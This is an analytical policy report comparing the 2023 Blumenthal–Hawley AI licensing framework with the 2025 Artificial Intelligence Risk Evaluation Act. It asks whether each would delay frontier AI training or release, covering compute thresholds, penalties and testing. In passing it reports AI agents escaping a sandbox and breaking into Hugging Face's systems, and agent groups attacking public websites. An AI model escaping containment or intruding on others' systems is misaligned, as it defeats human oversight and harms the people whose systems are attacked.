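# The Blumenthal–Hawley AI framework of 2023 and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025: would either have delayed frontier AI?

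## The two proposals and what counts as delay

US Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, have twice proposed federal oversight of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Their 2023 framework would have required developers of these models to obtain a license. Their 2025 bill would instead require developers to take part in a government testing program. Congress has enacted neither. Whether either would have slowed frontier AI depends on what it would have required, when in a model's development the requirement would have applied, and whether "slowed" means a later start to training, a later launch, or higher legal costs.

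The 2023 framework, "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act", is a single page of principles published by Senator Blumenthal's office, not a bill. Its first item is a licensing regime run by a new, independent federal oversight body. Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" (the page gives GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as an example) would register with that body. To get a license, they would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents, and the oversight body could audit applicants. The other items cover liability, export controls, transparency and consumer protection. The page sets no deadline for licensing decisions and does not specify whether a developer would need the license before training a model or only before releasing it.

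The 2025 bill, S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is a complete statutory text. It would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days from enactment to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. Developers of systems above a set amount of training compute would have to take part and hand over, on request, materials such as code, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). A developer that failed to do so could not deploy the system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Biometric Update, in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, described this as compulsory government testing before a model can reach the market. The bill's wording is looser, since it ties the right to deploy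 to taking part in the program and sets no score that a model must reach.

Training compute, the quantity that decides which systems the bill covers, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The bill's line is 10^26. For language models a standard rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses on each token, a token is a word or a piece of one, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. One trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give about 1.0 × 10^26, right at the line. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would need almost 8,000 years for a run of that size, and 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days. Developers plan these quantities before they start, so they usually know in advance whether a run will cross the line. A rule based on compute can therefore apply before there is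 any model to test.

### From the framework to the September 2026 letter

- 8 September 2023: Blumenthal and Hawley announced the framework. At the time they led the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, Blumenthal as chair and Hawley as its senior Republican. Blumenthal told CTInsider, a Connecticut news site, that he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog.
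- 12 September 2023: The subcommittee held a hearing on how to turn the framework into law, which Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023) summarized for the law firm's clients. Blumenthal there called the framework "a blueprint for a path forward to achieve legislation", in the words that his office published in *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.
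- 2024: A bipartisan Senate working group recommended at least $32 billion of federal spending on AI and on safeguards around it. Congress did little to follow up, as Scripps News recalled in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*.
- 21 July 2025: The two senators introduced a joint AI bill on another subject, the use of people's data and copyrighted works in training, which Senator Hawley's office announced in *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025).
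- 29 September 2025: Hawley introduced S. 2938 with Blumenthal as cosponsor. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.
- March 2026: Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined as a cosponsor.
- 15 September 2026: Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported a letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill.

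The two senators do not appear to have introduced a licensing bill since releasing the framework. The 2025 bill is therefore the closest to the promised legislation, although its central instrument is not licensing.

The bill has made little progress. After Blackburn joined, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* still listed the September 2025 referral as the latest action, with two cosponsors and no floor debate. Unlike Hawley, Blackburn sits on the Commerce Committee and chairs one of its subcommittees, so Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that the committee might now take up the bill, but warned that opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

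In their letter, the sponsors cited recent attacks on public websites and systems by groups of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." But according to Solender, House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would take no action on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, and President Trump had dismissed the need for regulation. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued for a separate law that would make companies liable for harm done by their agents (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). The 2025 bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech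 Policy Roundup*).

### Where a rule can act in the life of a model

Developers build a frontier model in stages. The longest single computation is usually the main training run. Thousands of chips adjust the model's weights over weeks or months until the model predicts its training data well. Before this run, developers spend a long period reserving chips, assembling data and testing their methods on smaller models. A rule that applied during this preparation could require them to give notice of a planned run or get permission to begin one.

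The developer then trains the raw model further to turn it into something people can use, giving it examples of good answers and rewarding it for solving problems or following instructions. One main training run can yield several products, and the developer can keep training a model after releasing it, so the date training finished often depends on how "finished" is defined.

Internal use often begins while this work continues. Employees, but no outsiders, use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Meanwhile, the developer's staff, and sometimes outside experts or a government office, test the model for dangerous abilities and for ways around its safeguards. Things can go wrong before any customer is involved. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform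 where developers store and share code, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

Outsiders usually get access in stages. Selected partners may come first, then paying customers, then the general public. A developer may also publish the weights for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

Government action in 2026 has affected several of these points. An executive order of 2 June asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, as MeriTalk reported in *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The administration also forced Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators then asked the administration to explain its standards. Their questions, in the *Senate AI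 Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office, cover restrictions on development, release, export, customer access and continued deployment.

The proposals differ most plainly on internal use. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organizations sent the Senate a letter calling for more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The 2025 bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment does not cover a company that uses its own model in-house. However, the duty to take part in the program can begin as early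 as the first steps toward a training run.

### Registration, license, evaluation and the power to refuse

Registration requires people to give an authority information, but not to get its consent. When parents register a birth, for example, the registrar only records it. For an AI developer, registration might mean filing a model's name, size and test results. Filing takes work, but the developer can go ahead once it has filed.

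A license is permission that a developer must hold and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. A license for an AI company could work like a driver's license, with a single wait at the start and one approval covering many models. A license for each model would bring a new wait every time. The 2023 framework refers to "companies seeking licenses" but also calls for the registration of information about models, so it could be read either way, and the two readings have very different consequences for release dates.

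Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before outsiders get access to it. Evaluation alone does not give the evaluator power to block a release, though the findings may well change what the developer and its customers decide to do.

A home inspector has no power to refuse. For AI, that power would be the legal authority to stop a training run or a release because of what a review found. A city building inspector has a similar power and can withhold the certificate of occupancy if a finished building's wiring is unsafe, which keeps the building empty until the owner fixes it. Every real license carries some power to refuse, since otherwise it would only be registration. An evaluation program may not, because a legislature can make evaluation compulsory without letting the evaluator block anything. On its face, the 2025 bill does this, since its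 deployment ban applies to developers who skip the evaluation but not to those whose systems do badly in it.

### Two kinds of delay

A release delay is the number of days by which a rule moves a model's release past the date the developer would otherwise have chosen. It can be much shorter than the review that causes it, because the review may run while the developer is still doing other work. Suppose that a developer hands over a model with p days of its own preparation left, that the government's review takes g days, and that fixing problems which only the review uncovered takes another f days. If the release must wait for all of this, then

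release delay = max(0, g + f − p)

In a hypothetical example, a 30-day review that finds nothing would not delay a developer with 45 days of its own preparation left, but it would delay one with 10 days left by 20 days. If the review found a fault that took 25 days to repair, the second developer would lose 45 days. A review causes no delay by itself, however long it lasts, if the law does not require anyone to wait for the result. If an authority refuses approval and the developer cannot satisfy it, the delay has no upper limit.

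The release date also depends on which users are counted. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. In such a case, selected customers can have a model on time while the public waits. Anthropic's suspension of foreign access is a different case, because it interrupted service after release.

A training delay is the number of days by which a rule pushes the start or end of a training run past the developer's own schedule. A rule can cause one directly by requiring permission before the run. It can also cause one indirectly by holding up a release, if the developer was counting on the revenue to pay for its next run or has to move staff and chips from that run to deal with the review. Training and release delays can also occur separately. A finished model can sit in review for two months while its successor trains on schedule,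 and a run can start a month late without delaying the product's launch if the developer shortens the further training that follows.

Compliance also takes money and effort, but may not delay anything. Lawyers prepare filings, engineers answer questions, and security staff arrange for the government to handle model weights safely. The burden is heaviest for small developers, but it causes delay only when it holds up something that a release or training run is waiting for. For example, an engineer who spends a month on a government questionnaire delays the launch only if it depended on her other work that month.

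Neither proposal became law, so any claim that one of them would have delayed frontier AI is a counterfactual, comparing what developers did with what they would have done under a rule that never applied to them. For the 2023 framework, anyone making the comparison has to imagine a statute first, including its deadlines and the stage at which a developer would need a license. The 2025 bill's text exists, but the Department of Energy's procedures, staffing and test schedule do not. In both cases, developers' planned dates are mostly private, and developers postpone models for their own reasons, which should not be counted as delay caused by a rule. Developers would also have changed their plans if they knew a law was coming. A developer that expects a review requirement to take effect in March may release a model in February, earlier than it had planned, which would make the release delay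 for that model negative.

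## What the 2023 framework would have required

Blumenthal and Hawley dealt with licensing in one five-sentence paragraph. A statute based on it would have needed far more detail. Depending on how its drafters supplied that detail, a frontier developer might have waited for approval once, before every new model, or not at all.

### The licensing paragraph, phrase by phrase

According to the page from Senator Blumenthal's office, the framework would require companies to register with the oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The general-purpose test depends on what a model can do, while the high-risk test depends on how it is used. The maker of a small, cheap model that matches faces for the police might therefore have to register, while the maker of a much larger model that recommends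 films might not. Frontier developers would be covered by the general-purpose test regardless of how customers used their models.

The framework gives GPT-4 only as an example, so it is unclear which models it would have covered. If Congress had fixed the threshold at GPT-4's level of ability, the law would have covered more companies each year as training became cheaper, whereas a threshold that moved with the frontier would have covered only a handful. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, raised this problem at the hearing of 12 September 2023 (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2025). He asked Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, whether the law should cover the most powerful models of the moment or every model above a fixed level. Smith replied that people in industry, government and academia were still working on the answer. As a hard case, he described an academic's open-source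 model that does only four things well but that somebody could use to create the next virus.

The 2023 framework would have required covered companies to register, and its licensing requirements would have included "the registration of information about AI models". The senators did not specify that information or set a date for filing it.

To get a license, a developer would have to maintain four programs: pre-deployment testing, risk management (finding, ranking and reducing hazards), data governance (rules on where training data comes from and who may use it) and adverse incident reporting (telling the authority when a system has caused harm).

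The framework requires these programs to exist but sets no result that they must produce. Suppose a company's tests showed that its new model could help a novice break into a bank's computers. Under a literal reading of the framework, the company would still meet the testing condition because it had a testing program. A strict regulator might argue that the company's risk management had failed, but the framework contains no rule for deciding whether it had.

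The oversight body could audit the records and practices of "companies seeking licenses", which puts the audit at the application stage. The framework does not mention audits of companies that already held a license, though a statute would probably have added them.

The wording on state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, is weaker. The oversight body would cooperate with other enforcers, including by "considering" whether to give state attorneys general concurrent authority to enforce the same rules. Both senators had been attorneys general of their own states, and Blumenthal told the hearing that they had "a deep and abiding affection" for the office's enforcement powers. Concurrent enforcement could add to delay if a state attorney general could ask a court to block a release that the federal body had allowed. The framework does not cover such remedies.

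The paragraph ends with two duties for the oversight body. It would monitor technological developments and the economic effects of AI, such as those on employment. Its staff would follow strong conflict-of-interest rules, to guard against capture (a regulator coming to serve the industry it regulates) and against officials moving back and forth between the regulator and the industry. Neither duty would directly delay a model, but strict rules on past employment would make it harder to hire people who know how frontier models work, and a staff shortage would slow the review of applications.

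The framework's other four pillars would let regulators and private citizens take AI companies to court, restrict exports of models and hardware to adversary nations, require disclosures about models and AI-generated content, and give consumers rights such as human review of automated decisions. The export controls could hold back access abroad, but none of the other three would clearly make a developer delay releasing a model.

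### What the page leaves open

The framework has no compute threshold like the one in the 2025 bill. Its term "sophisticated" describes what a finished model can do, which a developer often learns only by testing the model after training. A license for training would therefore be hard to administer, because nobody could be sure which planned runs needed one. A license for release would avoid this difficulty, because there would already be a model to test.

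The framework sets no deadline for decisions, so a statute based on it could have treated 60 days of silence as approval or let applications wait indefinitely. It also sets no standard for refusal. A statute might have let the oversight body refuse only companies that lacked one of the four programs, in which case applicants would have known exactly how to get approval. If the body could also have refused a company because it considered a model too dangerous, applicants might have had no reliable way to satisfy it.

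In its commentary on the framework, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued that before the government can license firms, it needs to define the key elements of AI safety, responsibility and harm that companies should mitigate before deployment. CSET suggested its work with the AI Incident Database, a catalog of harms involving AI, as a starting point. Such a catalog helps most with harms that have already happened. A regulator might refuse to license a frontier model because of an ability that has never hurt anyone, and it would have to judge that ability from test results.

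The framework's largest omission is when a company would need the license, and readers at the time made different assumptions about this. Quartz (2023) described the license as a way to determine who could develop high-risk models, which implies a check before training. CSET wrote about harms that companies should mitigate before deploying a tool to the public, which fits a check before release.

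### Three readings of the license

On the weakest reading, the framework is a registration scheme with audits. The opening sentence of its licensing paragraph supports this, since it requires companies only to register. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023), also summarized the developers' duty as one to register. But the paragraph's heading calls for a "licensing regime", and the paragraph sets conditions for getting a license, which would make no sense if nobody needed one.

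The wording fits a license for companies better than one for individual models, because "maintaining" a testing program more naturally describes an organization, which can do it for years and across many models. The audit power also applies to companies. At the September hearing, Blumenthal described the proposal as a licensing regime "for companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development". News 12's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023) reported that AI companies would have to apply for licensing, and Crowell & Moring told clients that companies would register and then "pursue a license".

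Some evidence also supports reading the framework as requiring a permit for each model. The license requirements include information about models, and each model has to be tested separately before deployment, because good results for one prove little about the next. People moved easily between the two ideas. The CSET commentary, for example, refers to licensing "firms", but also quotes the center's executive director, who had told a House committee in June 2023 that a new agency might be needed "to license AI software".

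These readings lead to very different release delays. Suppose a developer releases six models in two years. Each time it applies to the oversight body, it has 60 days of its own preparation left. The body takes 90 days for each review and finds nothing to fix.

| Reading | Release delay |
|---|---|
| Registration with audits | None |
| Company license | 30 days for the first model, none for the other five |
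| Permit for each model | 30 days for each of the six |

Under a company license, a developer could avoid even the single delay by applying early, because the review concerns its programs and can begin long before its next model is ready. A new company would find this harder, because it might have to build all four programs from scratch and get approval before earning any revenue from its model.

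How long a model permit would delay a release depends heavily on which version the government has to test. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, wrote that OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 after developing it. A 90-day review that started alongside this work would have finished months before the work did. If the oversight body had insisted on testing the final version, however, the review could have started only after OpenAI's last change and would have delayed the release by almost 90 days. A permit law would also have to define what counts as a new model, since requiring a permit for every update would cause many more delays than requiring one only for major launches.

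Withdrawing a company license could stop all of a developer's planned releases, and new training runs as well if the license covered development, whereas withdrawing a permit would stop only one model. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed an agency that could "take that license away" at a hearing in May 2023.

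The framework is most naturally read as licensing companies, but Congress could also have required checks on models. For example, a statute might have made each company's license conditional on submitting test results before every release and waiting for a reply. The delays would then have been similar to those from requiring a permit for each model.

### What the 2023 hearings add

The subcommittee held hearings on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September 2023. Only the September witnesses were responding to the framework, but the earlier testimony is some evidence of what its sponsors had in mind. Blumenthal said in September that he could tie the framework's proposals to comments by Altman and other witnesses. He also said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship", so a later bill might have looked quite different.

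Altman made the broadest request. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the May hearing, he suggested licensing and testing requirements for the "development and release" of models above a capability threshold. Under this wording, licensing could have delayed training as well as release. His written testimony was less definite. It proposed "licensing or registration requirements" for the same two stages, and registration could mean only filing a notice. He was clearer about release. In an excerpt from the hearing that HygoNews reposted, he told Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana that he wanted models to pass specific tests before deployment, as well as independent audits. Requiring a model to pass a test goes well beyond the framework's requirement to maintain a testing program.

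Smith also supported licensing, and Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) quoted him calling the framework "a strong and positive step". At the hearing he compared the license to a driver's license. When Ossoff asked whether a developer would need it to train a model, to sell access to it or to deploy it, Smith answered that it should mostly be "a license to deploy". He then compared it to the certification a new Boeing airplane needs from the Federal Aviation Administration before an airline can fly it, and imagined a future "GPT-12" going through a similar process before release. His first example suggests a company license, but his detailed answer describes a permit for each major model.

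In his answer, Smith proposed a license for release but did not suggest that developers should need permission to start training. He thought they might have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended, so that it could follow the work. He also asked how to run such a system without having "the Government slow everything down", and suggested combining industry standards, national regulation and international coordination. Common standards would help developers prepare for a review, and coordination could save them from repeating it in other countries, but neither would limit how long a regulator could take.

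Altman and Smith were not independent of each other, because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, as Altman's testimony noted. Both companies could afford the programs a license would require. Smith acknowledged the risk to smaller competitors, saying a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could obtain one.

Other witnesses focused on testing. In May, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI entrepreneur, argued for a safety evaluation similar to a clinical trial, with independent scientists getting access to systems before wide release. In July, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for government-funded testing of the most powerful systems and for secure supply chains, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023). He warned that AI could make it easier to produce biological weapons.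 The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing page (2023) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as witnesses at the same hearing. The testing that Marcus and Amodei described is compatible with all three readings.

The main objection to licensing development came from companies less central to the chatbot race. In May, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than "regulating the technology itself". In September, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, accepted that services in high-risk sectors could need licenses, but argued that government could effectively regulate only the use and deployment of models. He said developers can train a model in a data center anywhere and carry its parameters on a large USB drive, so if they could not create models in the United States, they would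 do it somewhere else.

Dally's argument counts more against a license for training than against one for release. Even if a developer trained its model abroad, the United States could require a license before the developer sold access to American customers. NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to oppose limits on training, since it sells the chips developers use to train models. But according to Crowell & Moring's summary of his testimony, Dally also warned that frontier models might have unexpected abilities that are difficult to detect, and said that developers should not release models before they are safe.

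Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called measures such as audits, assessments and certifications necessary but insufficient, because companies can turn them into box-checking exercises. He wanted rules on how companies design AI systems, duties of loyalty and care toward the people they affect, and bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. Most of his examples concerned surveillance and personal data, so his bans would have done little to directly delay a general-purpose model. But his criticism of audits applies to the framework's license if a company can get one just by having the right programs.

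The senators had not agreed on a plan either. According to the law firm Pillsbury, three Democrats (Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker) and one Republican (Lindsey Graham) supported the idea of a federal AI agency at the May hearing. In September, Kennedy said that Congress was not nearly ready to write a well-designed bill and would more likely take "baby steps". He preferred to start with his own bill, which would only require companies to tell consumers when AI had generated content and who owned the system.

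## What the 2025 bill would require

Unlike the 2023 framework, the 2025 bill has a numerical threshold, definitions of its main terms and a penalty. But its wording leaves room to argue about whether a developer would have to wait for government tests before releasing a model. Section 3 of the Senate text defines the terms, section 4 sets out developers' duties, and section 5 creates the evaluation program.

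### Systems and developers within the bill's reach

The bill covers any AI system that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, whatever the system can do and however customers use it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition by rule, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers and then go to the president, so the Secretary could not change the threshold alone, even if it came to cover dozens of unremarkable models or to miss the most dangerous ones. Biometric Update presented this procedure as a way to keep the threshold current as the technology advances, but it would add little, since Congress can already amend any statute.

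A covered developer is a person or company that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The definition covers more than the companies that train frontier models. A firm that buys a model outright is covered as its owner, and a firm that downloads a model's published weights and retrains them heavily may be covered for substantially modifying it.

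The definition also includes a person "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the better reading is that the duties can begin before the run does. The bill does not specify which steps count, but reserving chips or assembling data for a particular run might be enough, so a developer could have duties months before it had a model. The definition of a covered system is in the past tense, and a developer could argue that a planned system has not yet been "trained using" anything. But the words about initiating a training run would then have almost no effect, and courts usually try to give effect to every phrase in a statute.

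The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI. In a post titled *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI welcomed the bill but regretted that it lacked disclosure requirements before training or internal use. Developers would owe information only "on request", so they would not automatically have to file anything before a training run. But the Secretary could send a request as soon as a developer had taken steps toward the run, and a developer that ignored it would owe the daily fine. The run could still go ahead, because section 4 forbids only deployment.

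The bill counts any access outside the developer's custody as deployment, so the ban would cover a private preview for ten partner companies as well as the publication of a model's weights. It might also cover giving access to outside safety testers, though a developer could argue that the ban applies only to deployment "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" and that testing is not commerce in this sense. If testing does count, the ban could apply some weeks before a launch, when developers often bring in outside testers.

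### The duties and the ban

Section 4 requires covered developers to participate in the evaluation program and to provide, on request, materials "necessary to carry out the program". These may include the system's code, training data, weights, and interface or other implementation, as well as detailed information about its training and architecture. The bill sets no time limit for answering a request and no procedure for disputing one.

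Weights are especially sensitive because anyone who has them and enough computing hardware can run the model. In *Review*, a post on the Chemical Facility Security News blog, Coyle (2025) pointed out that nothing in the bill would limit the department from sharing what it received, either on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act. That act's exemption for trade secrets would probably protect weights from public requests. Even so, a developer might want written assurances before handing over the weights, and negotiating those assurances could take much longer than copying the files.

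The bill bars any person from deploying a covered system "unless that person is in compliance with subsection (a)", which contains these duties. The condition applies to the developer rather than to each system. If a company withheld the training data for one model, it would apparently lose the right to deploy all its covered models, including any that the department had already tested. But a company that had met both duties could release its next model without separate clearance.

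### The program's eight activities

Under section 5, the program would:

1. offer standardized and classified testing, to collect data on how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident";
2. use testing methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that the department expects in the real world, including attacks by expert red teams;
3. arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and blind evaluations, where feasible;
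4. give participants a formal report on the risks and safety measures that the tests identified;
5. develop recommended plans for containing a system, handling emergencies and reducing the risks found;
6. provide evidence for standards, guidelines and options for regulation;
7. help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence;
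8. develop options for government oversight, possibly including nationalization, if superintelligence seems likely.

None of these activities determines whether a developer may release a model. The fifth comes closest, but it produces only recommendations, which section 4 does not require developers to follow. Within 360 days, the Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

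The definition of an adverse AI incident would make a poor test for release in any case. It includes serious dangers, such as weaponization by a foreign adversary and threats to critical infrastructure. But it also includes every "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines broadly enough to cover a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". A chatbot that writes four paragraphs when a user requested three would fit. Every current model would have some chance of causing such an incident, so the department could not approve any of them if it had to require zero risk. The broad definition is much less of a problem for a program that collects data and reports how often different incidents occur.

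### Whether testing must finish before release

Press reports made the bill sound stricter than it is. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers could not deploy a model until it met "the bill's required safety criteria", and would pay fines for each day that it operated "without government clearance". The bill contains neither safety criteria nor a clearance procedure. Biometric Update likewise referred to "pre-market approvals", although the bill does not assign any official to approve AI systems.

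The sponsors' own description was closer to the bill's text. The press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), described a requirement to "submit product information" to the department before deployment. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), which drew on a memo about the bill, reported that developers would have to submit information and could not deploy until they complied with the program's requirements. Neither mentioned passing a test. But in the press release, Blumenthal complained that AI companies had rushed out products that "often lack basic due diligence and testing", so he may have expected the bill to lead to more testing before release.

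How long a developer would have to wait depends on what it means to "participate" in the program, which the bill does not define.

On the narrower reading, a developer participates by joining the program, answering the Secretary's requests and making its system available for testing. It could then release the system while the tests continued. Several parts of the text support this reading. The program must "offer" testing, which is an odd word for a step that every developer must complete before release. The ban depends on compliance with section 4(a), which does not mention test results or reports. The bill's stated purpose is to give Congress data for later decisions, and the department can still collect data on a model after its release. Congress can also be much more explicit when it wants a product to wait for approval. Federal drug law, for example, forbids a company to market a new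 drug unless an approval of its application is in effect.

On the broader reading, a developer has not participated in a testing program until the program has tested its system. The first activity on the list concerns the likelihood of incidents "for a given advanced AI system", which suggests a separate test for each new model. Under the fourth, "participating entities" would receive a report based on testing outcomes, which suggests that every participant would have been tested. A supporter of this reading could add that banning deployment would achieve little if a developer could satisfy the law by signing up the day before. But the ban would still give developers a strong reason to hand over their code, data and weights, which they might otherwise refuse to do.

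The narrower reading fits the text better. The Department of Energy might still adopt the broader one in its procedures, but the only rulemaking the bill expressly provides for is a proposal to change the definition of a covered system. After the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. A developer that disagreed with the department could therefore ask a court to decide the question independently, though a lawsuit might well take longer than the tests.

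Suppose a developer has 30 days of its own preparation left and the department needs 90 days to test the model. On the narrower reading, the bill would not delay release as long as the developer could answer the department's requests within those 30 days. On the broader reading, it would delay release by 60 days. Repairs can lengthen a delay under a real license, but they add nothing to either figure here because the bill does not require developers to fix the faults that tests find. The bill sets no deadline for testing, however, so on the broader reading a department that took 300 days would delay release by 270.

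Even on the narrower reading, the department could hold up a launch with a late request. If it asked for the final weights and the full training data a week before the release date, the developer might not be in compliance, and so might be unable to deploy, until it had delivered them. An official who disliked a model could misuse this power by sending one request after another. The developer could object that the materials were not "necessary to carry out the program", but it would have to wait for a ruling or launch and risk the fine.

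Coyle wrote that the bill would not let the department regulate developers, but that compulsory disclosure, backed by a penalty, would amount to "a de facto regulatory scheme". That is fair, since a company that must hand over its weights or stop selling its model is being regulated. But a developer that met both duties could legally release its model even if the department's tests showed that the model could help a novice build a biological weapon.

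### The start-up gap

Section 4 sets no effective date, so under the default rule for federal statutes it would take effect on the day the bill became law. Developers would be required to participate in the program from that day, although the Department of Energy would have up to 90 days to create it.

Read literally, the ban would stop every covered deployment in the meantime, because nobody can participate in a program that does not yet exist. A developer that kept its system deployed for all 90 days would owe at least $90 million. A court would be much more likely to hold that the duty to participate begins when the program does. Judges generally avoid interpretations that make a law impossible to obey, and neither sponsor suggested that the bill was meant to shut down frontier AI sales for three months. But companies would have to decide what to do before any court had ruled, and a cautious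 one might postpone a launch planned for those weeks or rush it out before enactment.

The gap could also last longer than 90 days, because the bill sets no consequence for a late start and, as Coyle noted, provides no new funding. The department could formally meet the deadline by appointing a director and opening a registration page before it had anyone to run tests. Developers could then register and continue releasing systems under the narrower reading of "participate", but under the broader reading every new release would have to wait until the department had hired testers and completed its first evaluations.

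The bill makes no exception for models already on sale. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that developers could not deploy "new models" until they complied, but the ban does not include the word "new". A company that sells access to a model through an app or a programming interface provides that access every day, so continuing to run an existing service looks like deployment under the bill's definition. A developer that had already published a model's weights would be in a different position, because other people could keep using their copies without further action from the developer. It would still have to participate in the program if it still owned the model.

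The broader reading, under which participation means completing the tests, has a serious problem. Companies would have to withdraw existing covered models until the department had tested them, and millions of customers would lose services they had been using for months. The sponsors never mentioned such a result. Under the narrower reading, a company could keep its services running by registering when the program opened and answering requests as they arrived.

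Congress could solve both problems with a short amendment. For example, section 4 could take effect 60 days after the department certified that the program was ready, with a further six months for models already on the market. The amendment should also address the end of the program, because the seven-year limit applies to the program but not to the duties in section 4. The ban would remain in the statute after the program closed, though a court would presumably treat the duty to participate as having lapsed.

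### The size of the fine

A developer that violates either the duties or the ban "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation". It could therefore be fined without having released anything. For instance, if it refused to hand over information throughout a 100-day training run, the minimum fine would be $100 million.

Over a full year, the minimum comes to $365 million. Biometric Update judged the daily amount high enough to hurt even the largest AI companies and to stop them from treating it as a cost of doing business. That is doubtful if they pay only the minimum. In August 2026, according to You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, OpenAI's revenue run rate (its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) was more than $40 billion. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026), citing Bloomberg, had reported nearly the same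 figure two weeks earlier. This is about $110 million a day, so

minimum fine / revenue ≈ $1 million / $110 million ≈ 0.9%

A year earlier, just before the senators introduced the bill, You and Bye put OpenAI's revenue run rate at $13 billion, so the minimum fine would have been 2.8 percent of revenue. The bill does not adjust the fine for inflation or company size, so the fine becomes a smaller share of revenue as the industry grows. For a smaller developer with $1 billion in annual revenue, about what Anthropic had at the start of 2025, the minimum would be 36.5 percent.

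For a company deciding whether to wait, the most relevant comparison is between the fine and the extra revenue from the new model. At OpenAI's size in August 2026, a launch that raised revenue by 1 percent would bring in about $1.1 million a day, slightly more than the minimum fine. A major new model could easily raise revenue by more. If the fine stayed at the minimum, a large developer could come out ahead by releasing the model illegally and paying the fine.

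A company could not count on paying only the minimum, however. Nextgov reported the fine as $1 million a day, but the bill sets it at "not less than" that amount, with no upper limit except the Constitution's ban on excessive fines. The bill does not specify who would set a higher fine or what factors they would consider. It is also unclear whether a company that broke both the duties and the ban would owe $1 million or $2 million a day, and whether three unlawful releases would count as one violation or three. Openly breaking a federal law would have other consequences, especially for a company that sells to the government. The uncertainty probably makes the penalty a stronger deterrent than the minimum fine alone would be.

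### Which models exceed 10^26 operations

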